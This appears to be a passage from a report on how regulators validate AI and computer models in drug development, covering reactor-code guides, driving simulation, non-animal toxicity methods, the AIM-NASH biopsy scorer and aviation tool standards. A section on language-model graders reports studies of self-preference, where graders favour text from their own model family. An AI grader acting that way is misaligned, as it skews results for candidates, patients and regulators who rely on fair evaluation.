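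All the tests must use the frozen version of the model that the company submitted, since even small changes can affect results that seem unrelated. Companies objected to the burden this process might place on minor updates. *Publication of Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120* (Eltawila, 2005) reports that this was the main concern in two rounds of public comment and that the NRC's staff responded with a worked example of a lighter review. After a small change, such as a new heat transfer formula, the company may repeat only the tests that involve heat transfer, plus some others to check that nothing else broke.

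This shortcut doesn't work well for learned models, because retraining can change every weight at once, leaving no unaffected part that can be skipped in retesting. Running a retrained model on stored cases costs far less than repeating a reactor experiment. The main expense is finding new cases, which are needed because a company that keeps adjusting its model to the same test set will eventually fit the model to that set too.

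*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticizes the process for leaving subjective judgments implicit, which makes the validation hard to follow. It recommends methods that explicitly treat the assessment as a decision. The same criticism applies to a drug company's statement that a test population is "representative", unless the company lists the differences it considered and says why they don't matter.

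The NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in February 2026, still shows the original December 2005 version of Regulatory Guide 1.203. A 2015 review identified issues for future consideration but led to no revision. The guide may now be revised, because a May 2025 executive order requires a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations and guidance, and the NRC (2026) proposed broad changes to reactor licensing in July.

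### Simulated driving

With automated cars, the AI is the product, and the simulation supplies evidence about it. Test drives produce too few dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road, so manufacturers simulate many of them. A simulation can easily make the AI look safer than it is, for instance if the simulated camera images are clearer than real ones taken in heavy rain.

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have therefore set credibility requirements for simulation tools since 2022. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, has similar requirements for systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Both sets of rules cover what the simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the system under test. As in medicine, the depth of the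 assessment depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how badly an error could hurt someone.

The manufacturer verifies the code, estimates numerical errors and compares simulated results with physical tests. It can do this for separate parts, such as the models of a radar sensor or the car's motion, as well as for the complete set of tools. This is close to the NRC's division into separate and integral tests. Testing the parts separately helps locate the cause when a simulated car brakes sooner than the real one. The manufacturer also documents the tools' releases and the origin of their input data. The approval authority audits this material and may test the complete set of tools itself.

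### Independent data without an independent tester

In its draft, the FDA asks for independent test data, but the company that built the model can still choose the test cases, run the test and write the report. M15's external validation also concerns the data, not who runs the test. The NRC's reviewers, by contrast, should confirm that outside experts who had no direct part in developing the code reviewed it at key steps.

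Choosing the best of several models can make a large difference to the test result even if every test case is new to them. An AI with a true sensitivity of 85% has about a 22% chance of catching at least 45 of 50 reactions. If a company tries ten such models and their errors are unrelated, at least one has a 92% chance of reaching 45. Models trained on the same data tend to share errors, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 22%. The company could then submit the highest-scoring model and accurately describe how it kept the test data separate.

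M15 offers some protection by recommending that applicants write down their analysis plan before they access the data or run the analysis. For Drug A, however, the company already holds the data from its earlier trials, and a reviewer can't easily tell what its staff tried before they wrote the plan. An outsider who kept the test cases and scored one frozen model once would solve this problem. But outside testers would need access to confidential patient data, and outside testing would be excessive for a camera that checks fill levels alongside manual measurements.

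Drug A's company could get much of the benefit from the new trial itself. It could keep the first 300 participants in the hospital whatever the AI predicted, and deposit the predictions with an outside party before each dose. The company then couldn't have trained the AI on those outcomes or picked the model that happened to fit them. At the assumed rate, about 15 of the participants would have the reaction. Even if the AI caught all 15, the confidence interval for the share of reactions it catches would extend down to 78%, so this wouldn't replace the larger test.

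## Validating non-animal test methods

Drug A's company can compare its model's predictions with reactions in people. Before a new drug is first given to people, there are no human reactions to compare, so companies have usually tested it in animals. They now also submit results from new approach methodologies (NAMs), which are tests without live animals. Examples include cell assays, organ chips (small devices in which human cells grow under flowing liquid) and computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure. Computer models made up 49% of the NAMs that companies submitted to the FDA's drug center over 15 years, according to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026).

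A 2022 law made clear that non-animal tests can support an application for a first human trial. In April 2025, the FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* set a goal of making animal studies the exception within three to five years. The agency started with monoclonal antibodies, lab-made proteins that bind to one target in the body. A typical antibody program uses 144 monkeys or other primates, at up to $50,000 each, and their immune systems often react differently from ours. In 2006, all six volunteers given an antibody called TGN1412 had a life-threatening immune reaction, although monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the planned human dose.

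The FDA also argues that over 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. This is weaker evidence than the TGN1412 case. Many of those drugs failed because they didn't work, and the figure leaves out the drugs that companies dropped after they poisoned animals. It therefore can't show how often a toxic drug passes an animal test.

After a year, the FDA reported that validated alternatives existed for skin sensitization (allergy caused by skin contact) and for impurities that damage DNA, but not for developmental or chronic toxicity. According to the FDA's *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, a rule issued in September 2026 updated the agency's terminology to recognize NAMs but did not change its standards of evidence.

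### Four features of a validated method

The FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), issued in March and still a draft in November, asks applicants to address four features. The first is the context of use. A company could propose using a liver chip to decide how closely doctors should monitor trial participants, but "predicts liver toxicity" would be too vague.

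The second is human biological relevance. A liver model should contain the relevant cell types and perform liver functions such as producing albumin and breaking down drugs. Some drugs become toxic only after liver enzymes convert them, so a test on cells without those enzymes would miss the toxicity.

The third feature, technical characterization, covers the protocol, the criteria for a positive result, the method's sensitivity and specificity, and its stability across donors and batches of cells. With an organ chip, the company also has to show that the device doesn't absorb the drug, because absorption would lower the dose that reaches the cells and could make a toxic drug look safe.

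Finally, the method has to be fit for purpose, meaning that it helps the FDA make a decision. It might replace an animal study, fill a gap that animal studies leave, or confirm their findings. If an established method exists, the applicant should show that the new one characterizes the risk at least as well.

Most of the FDA's technical advice is about cells, culture media and devices, even though about half of the submitted NAMs are computer models. The FDA gives little advice there on training data or their overlap with test data, so applicants have to turn to its separate draft on AI for those topics.

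The FDA distinguishes validation from qualification. Validation shows that a method is accurate, reliable and relevant for one context of use. Qualification lets any company rely on a tool for a stated use, as with an AI that reads liver biopsy slides. Even a qualified method needs validation, because reviewers have to know how good its data are and how to interpret them. *FDA draft guidance operationalizes animal testing phaseout*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the agency may care less about formal qualification than about whether the method is valid for a given submission.

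The FDA will also consider results from a method that nobody has validated, because its reviewers weigh them alongside everything else they know about the drug. Suppose a drug damages rats' livers, and the company shows that rat liver cells convert it into a poison while human liver cells do not. That experiment answers the concern that the drug will damage human livers in the same way, even though it is not a validated test of liver safety.

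An unvalidated test is less useful when the company offers a clean result as general evidence of safety, because a pass means little until someone has measured how often toxic drugs pass. Hogan Lovells cites an article in which FDA reviewers describe challenging or rejecting NAM submissions because of an unclear context of use, weak human relevance, incomplete technical characterization or gaps in the data.

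### Trials across several laboratories

The older way to get a method accepted is a ring trial. An organizer sends coded samples of the same chemicals to several laboratories, usually at least three, which follow the same protocol without knowing what they are testing. If their results agree, the method doesn't depend on one team's skill. Regulators need some assurance about laboratories in other countries because the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) accept safety data from one another when a laboratory has followed an OECD test guideline and good laboratory practice.

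In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) published a new approach to validation in 2024. Ten of its 17 member agencies at the time took part, according to ICCVAM's *Biennial Progress Report 2022-2023* (2024). *Validation Powerlifting* (Daniel, Casey and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the approach as holding that confidence in a method should not rest solely on a ring trial or a comparison with animal data. ICCVAM instead wants evidence suited to the intended use, and its key concepts are context of use, biological relevance, technical characterization, data integrity, transparency and independent review. The FDA's draft cites ICCVAM's new approach for its definition of validation, but the draft's four features do not include data integrity, transparency or independent review, the concepts that would matter most when the applicant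 built the method.

The OECD is revising its validation guidance, and ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* gives 2027 as the expected completion date. Some toxicologists want to keep ring trials compulsory, because these trials expose protocols that only the inventor can follow. They also dispute that the trials cause most of the delay. The ring trial of KeratinoSens, a skin-cell test, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD didn't adopt the test until 2015.

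A ring trial would prove very little about a computer model. A frozen program with no randomness gives every laboratory the same answer to the same input, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the trial would mostly show whether users enter the chemical in the same way. Independent review and new test data have to provide assurance instead.

### Computer predictions of toxicity

Toxicologists call a model that predicts a chemical's effects from its structure a (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, or (Q)SAR. OECD countries agreed in 2004 that a model offered to regulators should come with five things, which the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) restates:

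1. A defined endpoint, meaning a specific property that someone can measure, such as the result of a particular test.
2. An unambiguous algorithm. A language model whose answers vary would struggle here.
3. A defined domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions are reliable.
4. Appropriate measures of how well the model fits its training data, how stable it is, and how well it predicts new chemicals.
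5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

Regulators found in practice that a valid model can still make unacceptable predictions, so the OECD added four principles for individual predictions: the input is correct, the chemical lies within the model's domain, the prediction is reliable, and the outcome suits the regulatory purpose. Assessors work through a checklist and can rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. The experts did not settle how to measure a model's performance on new chemicals, because scientists don't agree on a method. The OECD's fourth principle for models, which covers performance, therefore has no standard measure, and an applicant can choose whichever one makes its model look best.

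Nickel sulfate, a salt used in metal plating, shows why a model's domain matters. Most skin allergens bind to proteins in the skin, but metals and their salts may act through a different mechanism, according to the *Evaluation of the Global Performance of Eight In Silico Skin Sensitization Models*. Suppose a company trains a model on carbon-based molecules to recognize groups of atoms that react with proteins. Nickel sulfate contains none of those groups, so the model may predict it is harmless, although nickel is one of the most common causes of contact allergy. A well-designed program would report that the chemical is outside its domain and give no prediction.

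### The evidence on skin allergy

Regulators have more experience with skin sensitization than with almost any other use of NAMs. The animal reference is the local lymph node assay, in which staff apply a substance to the ears of mice and measure cell growth in the nearby lymph nodes. No single non-animal test could replace this assay, so toxicologists developed "defined approaches", which are fixed procedures for combining data from several non-animal sources (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022, *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*).

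In 2018 Nicole Kleinstreuer and colleagues tested six defined approaches on 128 substances and compared the results with mouse and human data. Some approaches used neural networks or other machine learning, while others used simple decision rules. Several of the six performed at least as well as the mouse test.

The OECD adopted Guideline 497 in 2021. Its simplest approach uses three laboratory tests, which measure whether a chemical binds to protein fragments, activates skin cells and activates immune cells. Two matching results decide the answer. Two other approaches replace the skin-cell test with a computer prediction. The guideline gives these figures for the two-out-of-three rule, leaving out chemicals with inconclusive results:

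| Method | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | Mouse test | 82% | 85% |
| Two out of three | Human data | 89% | 88% |
| Mouse test | Human data | 94% | 22% |

The mouse test missed fewer human allergens than the non-animal two-out-of-three rule (6% against 11%), but it also flagged most of the harmless chemicals. A harmless chemical is 8 times as likely as an allergen to pass the two-out-of-three rule (a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.11), and about 3.7 times as likely to pass the mouse test (0.22 / 0.06). If these figures are right, a pass on the non-animal rule is the stronger evidence of safety. The human data included few harmless chemicals, so both specificities (0.88 and 0.22) are imprecise.

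Repeating the mouse test on the same chemical doesn't always give the same result either. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) collects analyses of repeated animal tests. In one, repeat tests gave the same category for 80% of non-sensitizers, 68% of weak sensitizers, 63% of moderate ones, 58% of strong ones and 92% of extreme ones. In another, which used international hazard classes, the figure was only 52% for chemicals that need no classification. For a yes-or-no result, *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* cites a reproducibility of 77%.

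This variability limits how well any new method can score. If two runs of the mouse test agree 77% of the time and their errors are random, a single run matches the test's usual result about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). Even a perfect predictor of the usual result would agree with single runs only about 87% of the time. A model that scored 95% against single runs would probably have been trained on those same results.

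### When the reference is wrong

Repeating the mouse test can reduce random error, but not the errors that arise because mice are not people. Suppose an animal test gives the correct answer for humans 80% of the time and a new method does so 90% of the time, both on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, 100 chemicals would divide like this:

| | New method right | New method wrong |
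|---|---|---|
| Animal test right | 72 | 8 |
| Animal test wrong | 18 | 2 |

The two methods agree on 74 chemicals. They are both right on 72 and both wrong on 2. In the 26 disagreements, the new method is right 18 times, so it is right about humans 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the animal test. A regulator who treated the animal test as the truth would conclude that the new method is only 74% accurate. A method that copied the animal test, mistakes included, would score 100% even though it would be right about humans only 80% of the time.

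The 90% accuracy figure depends on the two tests' errors being independent, so it does not apply to every NAM with 74% agreement. Without that assumption, a NAM that agrees with this animal test on 74 of 100 chemicals could be right about humans for as few as 54 or as many as 94. It would be right for 54 if the animal test were correct in all 26 disagreements, and for 94 if the NAM were right for all 20 chemicals the animal test got wrong and wrong for 6 that the animal test got right.

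Models often share the errors of the tests they were trained on. The mouse test has frequently missed nickel, because mice lack the part of an immune receptor that nickel binds to in humans. A model trained on mouse results could learn to classify nickel as safe, and its predictions would then match the mouse results.

The best remedy is to compare both methods with human data, as toxicologists could for skin allergy. This is much harder for developmental toxicity, because nobody can deliberately expose pregnant women to suspected poisons, and regulators have only a limited number of known cases, such as thalidomide. If human data are missing, the company could at least investigate each disagreement between the methods instead of counting them all against the new one, though this would not find the errors that both methods share.

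### Too demanding or too lenient?

The Physicians Committee (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against animal experiments, welcomes the FDA's willingness to consider unvalidated methods. But it fears that guidance so focused on validation will lead companies and reviewers to wait for formal validation anyway. It also objects to treating animal studies as the gold standard, and wants contexts of use broad enough that closely related applications don't each need their own validation.

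Regulators hold NAMs to a stricter standard than animal tests. Karmaus and colleagues point out that regulators adopted most animal tests because of historical precedent, without a validation process. In one analysis of the rabbit eye test, repeating the test confirmed a result in the mildest category of irritation only 16% of the time. Regulators would not accept a NAM that performed like that. Still, an old test's weakness is not evidence that a new one works, and reviewers have decades of experience with how animal findings relate to later trials in people.

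Other scientists worry that the new methods will miss some toxicity. Alex Rubinsteyn, who uses machine learning to develop cancer vaccines and supports reducing animal tests, told The Scientist in *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* that the FDA's plan "could become a disaster" but could also make progress much faster. A dish of liver cells would not reveal harm that appears only after months of exposure or that results from one organ's effect on another.

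The FDA's own evidence gives this worry some support. Its roadmap presents blood-cell tests developed after the TGN1412 trial as a way to identify any antibody that might cause such a reaction. But the title of the study it cites for them calls the whole-blood version "poorly predictive for TGN1412 cytokine storm". The roadmap also reports that a liver chip identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers, so it missed about one in eight.

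The FDA's draft seems about right to let unvalidated methods add to the evidence but ask for a direct comparison when a non-animal method replaces an established test. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify which results the comparison should treat as correct. If reviewers use animal results as the standard, they will favor models that reproduce the errors of animal tests.

### A company's own toxicity model

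Applicants, regulators and competitors can all look up how the two-out-of-three rule performed on named chemicals. The protocol and the decision rule are public, and many laboratories use the tests, so someone outside the company is likely to notice a systematic error. A toxicity model built by an applicant usually has none of these advantages. Its training data may be confidential, and the OECD lets authorities accept limited information when there are commercial reasons for withholding the rest.

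The private model may still be the better one for the product under review. A company that has studied hundreds of close relatives of its drug has data that no public model could match. But the company also decides where the model's domain ends. Suppose it tests the model on 200 chemicals, and the model gets 90% right among the 100 that most resemble its training data and 60% right among the other 100. The company reports 90% accuracy and restricts the domain to the first group. If its new drug turns out to belong to the second group, the company can widen the domain to include it. Accuracy is 75% across the wider domain and 60% for chemicals like the drug, but a reviewer may see only the 90% figure.

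The applicant should fix the model's applicability domain before running it on the product, and report its accuracy separately for chemicals that differ from the training data about as much as the product does. If a public method exists, the applicant should also run the model on that method's reference chemicals and submit the method's result for the product. No validated public method exists yet for chronic or developmental toxicity, so the reviewer could compare the company's model only with animal studies.

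## AI that measures, grades or adjudicates data

Once a company tests its drug in people, it can record what happens to them instead of predicting it. Many of those records still depend on someone's judgment, for example about whether a scan shows a smaller tumor, whether a biopsy shows less scarring, or whether a participant died of heart disease (trial staff call this last judgment adjudication). Companies have begun to use AI for this work.

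In a trial of a liver drug, for example, doctors remove a small piece of each participant's liver before treatment and again about a year later. A laboratory stains and scans the tissue, and the AI turns each image into a score. The slides still exist, but the statisticians see only the scores. They count everyone whose score improved by a set amount as a responder, then compare the share of responders in the treated and placebo groups. That comparison is the trial's endpoint, the result by which the regulator judges the drug.

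### How scoring errors reach the result

Suppose 40% of the treated group and 20% of the placebo group really improve. The AI recognizes 80% of the people who improved and correctly rejects 80% of those who didn't. It will count 44% of the treated group as responders (32% rightly and 12% wrongly) and 32% of the placebo group, so a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. If the AI is equally accurate in both groups,

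measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity and specificity refer to detecting improvement. Random error of this kind blurs a drug's effect but can't create one. If the drug did nothing, the AI would count 32% as responders in both groups. The blurring is expensive, though. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the company would need about 80 people per group with perfect scores and about 250 with this AI's.

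Error that differs between the groups is more dangerous. Suppose the drug is useless and 20% of each group improve anyway, but the drug changes how liver cells take up the stain, and the AI sometimes mistakes this change for healing. It wrongly counts 30% of the unimproved participants as responders in the treated group, against 20% in the placebo group. The trial will show about 40% responders on the drug and 32% on placebo. Adding participants makes the problem worse because it reduces the random noise around the false difference. The useless drug has a 46% chance of a statistically significant result in its favor with 250 people per group, and a 96% chance with 1,000.

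Hiding the treatment assignments from the AI doesn't prevent differential error, because the AI's scores depend on the tissue, not the label. Someone has to compare the scores with a trusted reference separately in each group, and the company applying for approval has little reason to do so. It will want to reduce random error, which hides the benefit of a good drug, but differential error in the drug's favor helps the company. For side effects, even random error helps it, by making a harmful drug look more like the placebo.

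### AIM-NASH, the first qualified AI assessor

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. PathAI, a Boston company that sells pathology software, built a tool called AIM-NASH to score biopsies in MASH trials. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) was the agency's first for an AI tool. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) made AIM-NASH its first qualified AI drug development tool, almost six years after PathAI first met the agency about it. PathAI (2025) now sells it as AIM-MASH AI Assist.

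The tool scores four features on a scale that pathologists already used: fat (0 to 3), inflammation inside the liver's lobules (0 to 3), ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells, 0 to 2), and fibrosis (scarring, 0 to 4). Trials use these scores to decide who may enroll and to measure whether the drug worked.

Pathologists often disagree when they score liver biopsies. When two of them read the same slide in one of PathAI's studies, they gave the same score 70% of the time for fat but only 45% for inflammation. Ballooned cells are especially hard to recognize. Of the same 160 small image frames, one liver specialist found ballooning in 44%, another in 58% and a third in 69%. The EMA notes that years of training have not solved the problem. Trials therefore often have two pathologists score each biopsy and a third settle disagreements.

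PathAI had 76 pathologists make about 116,000 annotations of features on slides from earlier trials. One set of neural networks learned from these annotations to label every pixel of an image. A second set learned from ten pathologists' grades to turn the labeled images into scores. It also estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low and removed that bias from the final score.

PathAI collected 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials for the main validation study. An expert panel supplied the reference scores. At least three other pathologists scored each biopsy by hand, and a pathologist working with the AI also scored it. PathAI measured agreement with the panel by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. To pass, the AI-assisted scores had to have a kappa no more than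 0.1 below that of the manual scores, after allowing for sampling error.

| Agreement with the panel | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The AI-assisted scores passed on all four features. They were clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists disagree on most, but barely better on fat and scarring.

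A single pathologist is a lenient comparison, because in a trial the tool and one pathologist would replace the whole panel. After the EMA raised this, PathAI added an analysis that combined the manual readers' scores into a consensus. The AI-assisted scores stayed within the 0.1 margin but agreed with the reference panel slightly less well than that consensus did. PathAI nevertheless advertises the tool as "As accurate as a consensus of pathologists", while the FDA based its qualification on similarity to individual pathologists.

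The tool did less well with mild scarring. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies in the main study had no scarring, so PathAI could hardly test that grade. For separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the confidence interval extended to 0.129 below the manual readers, beyond the 0.1 margin. The AI-assisted pathologists found 9.3 percentage points more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 scarring than the manual readers did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the people without it. Many MASH trials enroll patients at those stages, so a trial using the tool would probably admit more people who don't qualify.

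All these figures use the panel's judgments as the correct answers, and PathAI chose the panel's members partly for their earlier work for the company. Evidence that doesn't depend on pathologists' opinions would be stronger, and there is some. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (2024) reports that the AI's measurements predicted how long patients with advanced scarring went without their disease progressing. But those measurements were continuous, while regulators qualified the tool for the usual whole-number scores.

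Consistency is the tool's clearest advantage. When PathAI ran it five times on the same image, it gave identical scores. When technicians rescanned the same slides on different days, 93% to 96% of the scores matched, and 85% to 91% matched when the slides were scanned at three different sites. Because scanning affects the scores, the EMA limited the qualification to one scanner model.

The EMA also limited the qualification to the current, locked version. It has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that uses a later version must document every change, however minor, in its own application, and major changes may require a new qualification. According to PathAI, American applicants can use the tool for its qualified purpose without the FDA's drug center reviewing it again. This saves work but makes a reliable record of the version more important.

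### Scoring old trials again

PathAI also ran the AI, without a pathologist, on biopsies from finished trials. In a mid-stage trial of the drug resmetirom, the trial's main pathologist found that 56% of treated patients and 26% of the placebo group had improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning. The AI's figures were 41% and 19%, and a second pathologist's were 42% and 19%. All three sets of scores showed a significant benefit. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the AI's scores produced a significant result.

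The EMA found these results reassuring because the AI made some effects look larger and others smaller, which didn't suggest a systematic bias. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each drug changes liver tissue in its own way, so the AI could consistently overstate one drug's effect and understate another's. PathAI also planned to analyze accuracy by treatment, but the opinion breaks the results down by time point and by the company that ran the trial, not by whether patients received the drug or a placebo.

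The more recent WAYFIND trial gave people with cirrhosis from MASH semaglutide, a pair of other drugs, all three together, or a placebo for 72 weeks, according to ConsultantLive. The trial's main goal was to reduce scarring without the disease worsening. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* reports that the three-drug combination missed this goal when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand but met it with the AI-assisted scores. PathAI concludes that the trial would have succeeded if its designers had planned to use the AI tool.

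That may be right, since less noise can reveal a real effect. But PathAI sells the tool, and the comparison came after the manual result was known. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a conventional significance test by luck. If the drug's maker could fall back on a second, independent set of scores, the chance would be almost 10%. Two readings of the same slides are not independent, so the real figure is between the two. A regulator should accept AI scores as the main result only if the drug's maker named the AI and its version in the trial plan.

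### What the pathologist adds

The FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation". They look at the slide and the AI's scores, then accept or reject the scores. Under the procedure that the EMA accepted, however, a pathologist who differs from the AI by one point still approves the AI's score. The biopsy goes to a second pathologist only if they differ by two points. PathAI designed this rule to keep pathologists' individual habits out of the scores.

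In the validation study, one-point disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2%. The AI's score therefore nearly always stood, which explains why the columns for the AI with and without a pathologist are almost identical. Yet trials often measure a change of only one point. In the late-stage resmetirom trial, a patient counted as having responded if scarring improved by at least one stage and the combined score for the other features did not worsen. The pathologist can catch a bad slide, a different disease or a gross error, but not a one-point error, which can decide whether a patient counts as having responded.

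Testing the person and the AI separately can't show how they will perform as a team, which is a good reason for the joint tests in the FDA's draft. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also overrules 5% of its correct answers. The missed errors make up 5% of all cases and the wrongly overruled answers another 4.5%, so the team is wrong 9.5% of the time, only slightly less often than the AI alone. Testing the reviewer without the AI would not show how often they miss its errors or overrule its correct answers.

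Reviewers often catch fewer than half of an AI's errors. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

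People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with errors planted in three of six cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors given sound advice scored 85%, and those given flawed advice scored 73%.

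The effect was smaller in an experiment closer to biopsy scoring. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the researchers reported that wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Having people record an answer before they see the AI's may help, and it at least lets a regulator measure how often they change their minds.

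Two of these three experiments used planted errors, which may have been easier or harder to spot than the errors an AI makes on its own, so none of the figures can be applied to AIM-NASH. The experiments do show that an applicant can't assume a high catch rate just because the reviewer is an expert.

### Language models as graders

Applicants can also use a language model to grade text, for example to decide whether hospital notes describe a heart attack. AI companies widely use such graders to test their own models. Much of the research on grader errors concerns self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor text that it or a related model wrote.

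Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained one copy of a small model on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and another copy on answers written by Google's Gemini 1.5. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each judge which copy answered better. On one set of questions, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won about 55% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and about 37% when Gemini was. Changing the judge reversed the winner, although neither judge was grading its own text.

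The effect can be large in practical decisions too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that, in simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose résumés were written by the grading model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when those models had answered wrongly, they were especially likely to prefer their own answer. Having them reason at length before judging reduced this problem. Companies have since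 replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

Self-preference would matter little in most drug trials, because people write the notes in both groups, but it could decide the outcome of a therapy chatbot trial. Suppose one group talks to the chatbot and the other to human therapists, and a language model grades the transcripts for quality of care. If the grader and the chatbot come from the same family of models, self-preference favors only the chatbot group, making it a differential error. Using a grader from another company would reduce the risk, but models from different companies may have learned from each other's output. The applicant should also have clinicians grade transcripts from both groups without knowing the model's grades.

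### What aviation asks of its tools

DO-330, an aviation standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check flight software. Engineers have to qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

The standard has five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how critical the flight software is. For software whose failure could cause a crash, the levels are as follows, with rough equivalents from a drug trial:

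| What the tool does | Level | Equivalent in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | 1 | An AI whose score becomes the endpoint |
| Checks the software, and its result justifies dropping a different check | 4 | An AI quality check that lets the company skip a later expert review |
| Checks the software and could miss an error, but replaces no other check | 5 | An AI that flags slides for a second look after pathologists have scored them all |

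At level 5, users mainly have to show that the tool meets their needs. At level 1, the tool's developer has to work about as rigorously as the developer of the flight software. The requirements for the same program can therefore differ greatly, depending on which of its users' tasks it replaces.

This suggests that regulators should base their demands on an AI assessor on which human check it replaces and how large an error must be for a later check to catch it. AIM-NASH belongs in the top row because its scores go into the endpoint, it replaces a panel, and the remaining pathologist changes a score only when it is off by two points. An applicant who wants lighter demands could have pathologists score every biopsy first and use the AI only to find likely mistakes. The same test would suit the AI tools that regulators use to review applications.

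DO-330 can't supply the tests themselves, because it relies on developers tracing a tool's behavior to written requirements, and nobody can write down in advance what each weight in a neural network should do. Evidence for a learned assessor has to come from comparing its scores, in both the treated and placebo groups, with those of experts who haven't seen the assessor's scores. Statisticians can also use the expert scores to correct the trial's estimate.

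The comparison needs many patients. In the example of the useless drug, the AI wrongly counted 30% of unimproved patients as responders in one group and 20% in the other. Experts would have to score about 290 unimproved patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. A trial with 250 people per group is too small for this, so an applicant that relies on AI scores in a trial of that size should either have experts score every biopsy as well or provide evidence from earlier trials of similar drugs.

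## What changes when the applicant built the AI

PathAI built its biopsy scorer to sell to many drug companies, and regulators examined it before any company could rely on it as a qualified tool. A company that builds a scorer or a toxicity model for its own product usually submits it for that product alone, and the reviewer depends on the company's account of how well the tool works.

An applicant that built the AI gains from approval and controls both the model and its tests. It chooses when to stop testing and sees every run that went badly, whereas the regulator sees only the runs in the application. A favorable result is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from someone who couldn't make those choices, and the reviewer can't tell how much weaker.

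A company that builds its own AI can bias it toward reassuring results without cheating. If a new model predicts that the company's drug will damage the liver, its scientists will look for a bug, perhaps find one, fix it and run the model again. If the model predicts no damage, they have less reason to look. Even if every correction is right, most of the remaining errors will make the drug look safer than it is.

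### Reporting the best of five runs

Take again the test that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Suppose the applicant may try five times, say with five versions of a model whose errors are independent, and report only the best result. An unsafe product now gets a passing report unless it fails all five times, so the share that pass is

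1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If the applicant reports the best result from five versions, 41% of unsafe products and nearly all safe ones would pass, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 / 0.41, or about 2.4. A pass would then raise a 50% probability of safety to only 71%, compared with 90% if the applicant had run a single version. With twenty versions, 88% of unsafe products would pass, and a pass would raise the probability to 53%.

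Such a search helps the applicant less when the versions share errors. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the extra runs wouldn't help at all and the ratio would stay at 9.5. Most reviewers won't know how many versions there were or how alike they are. A reviewer who knows there were five, but nothing about their similarity, can only place the ratio between 2.4 and 9.5.

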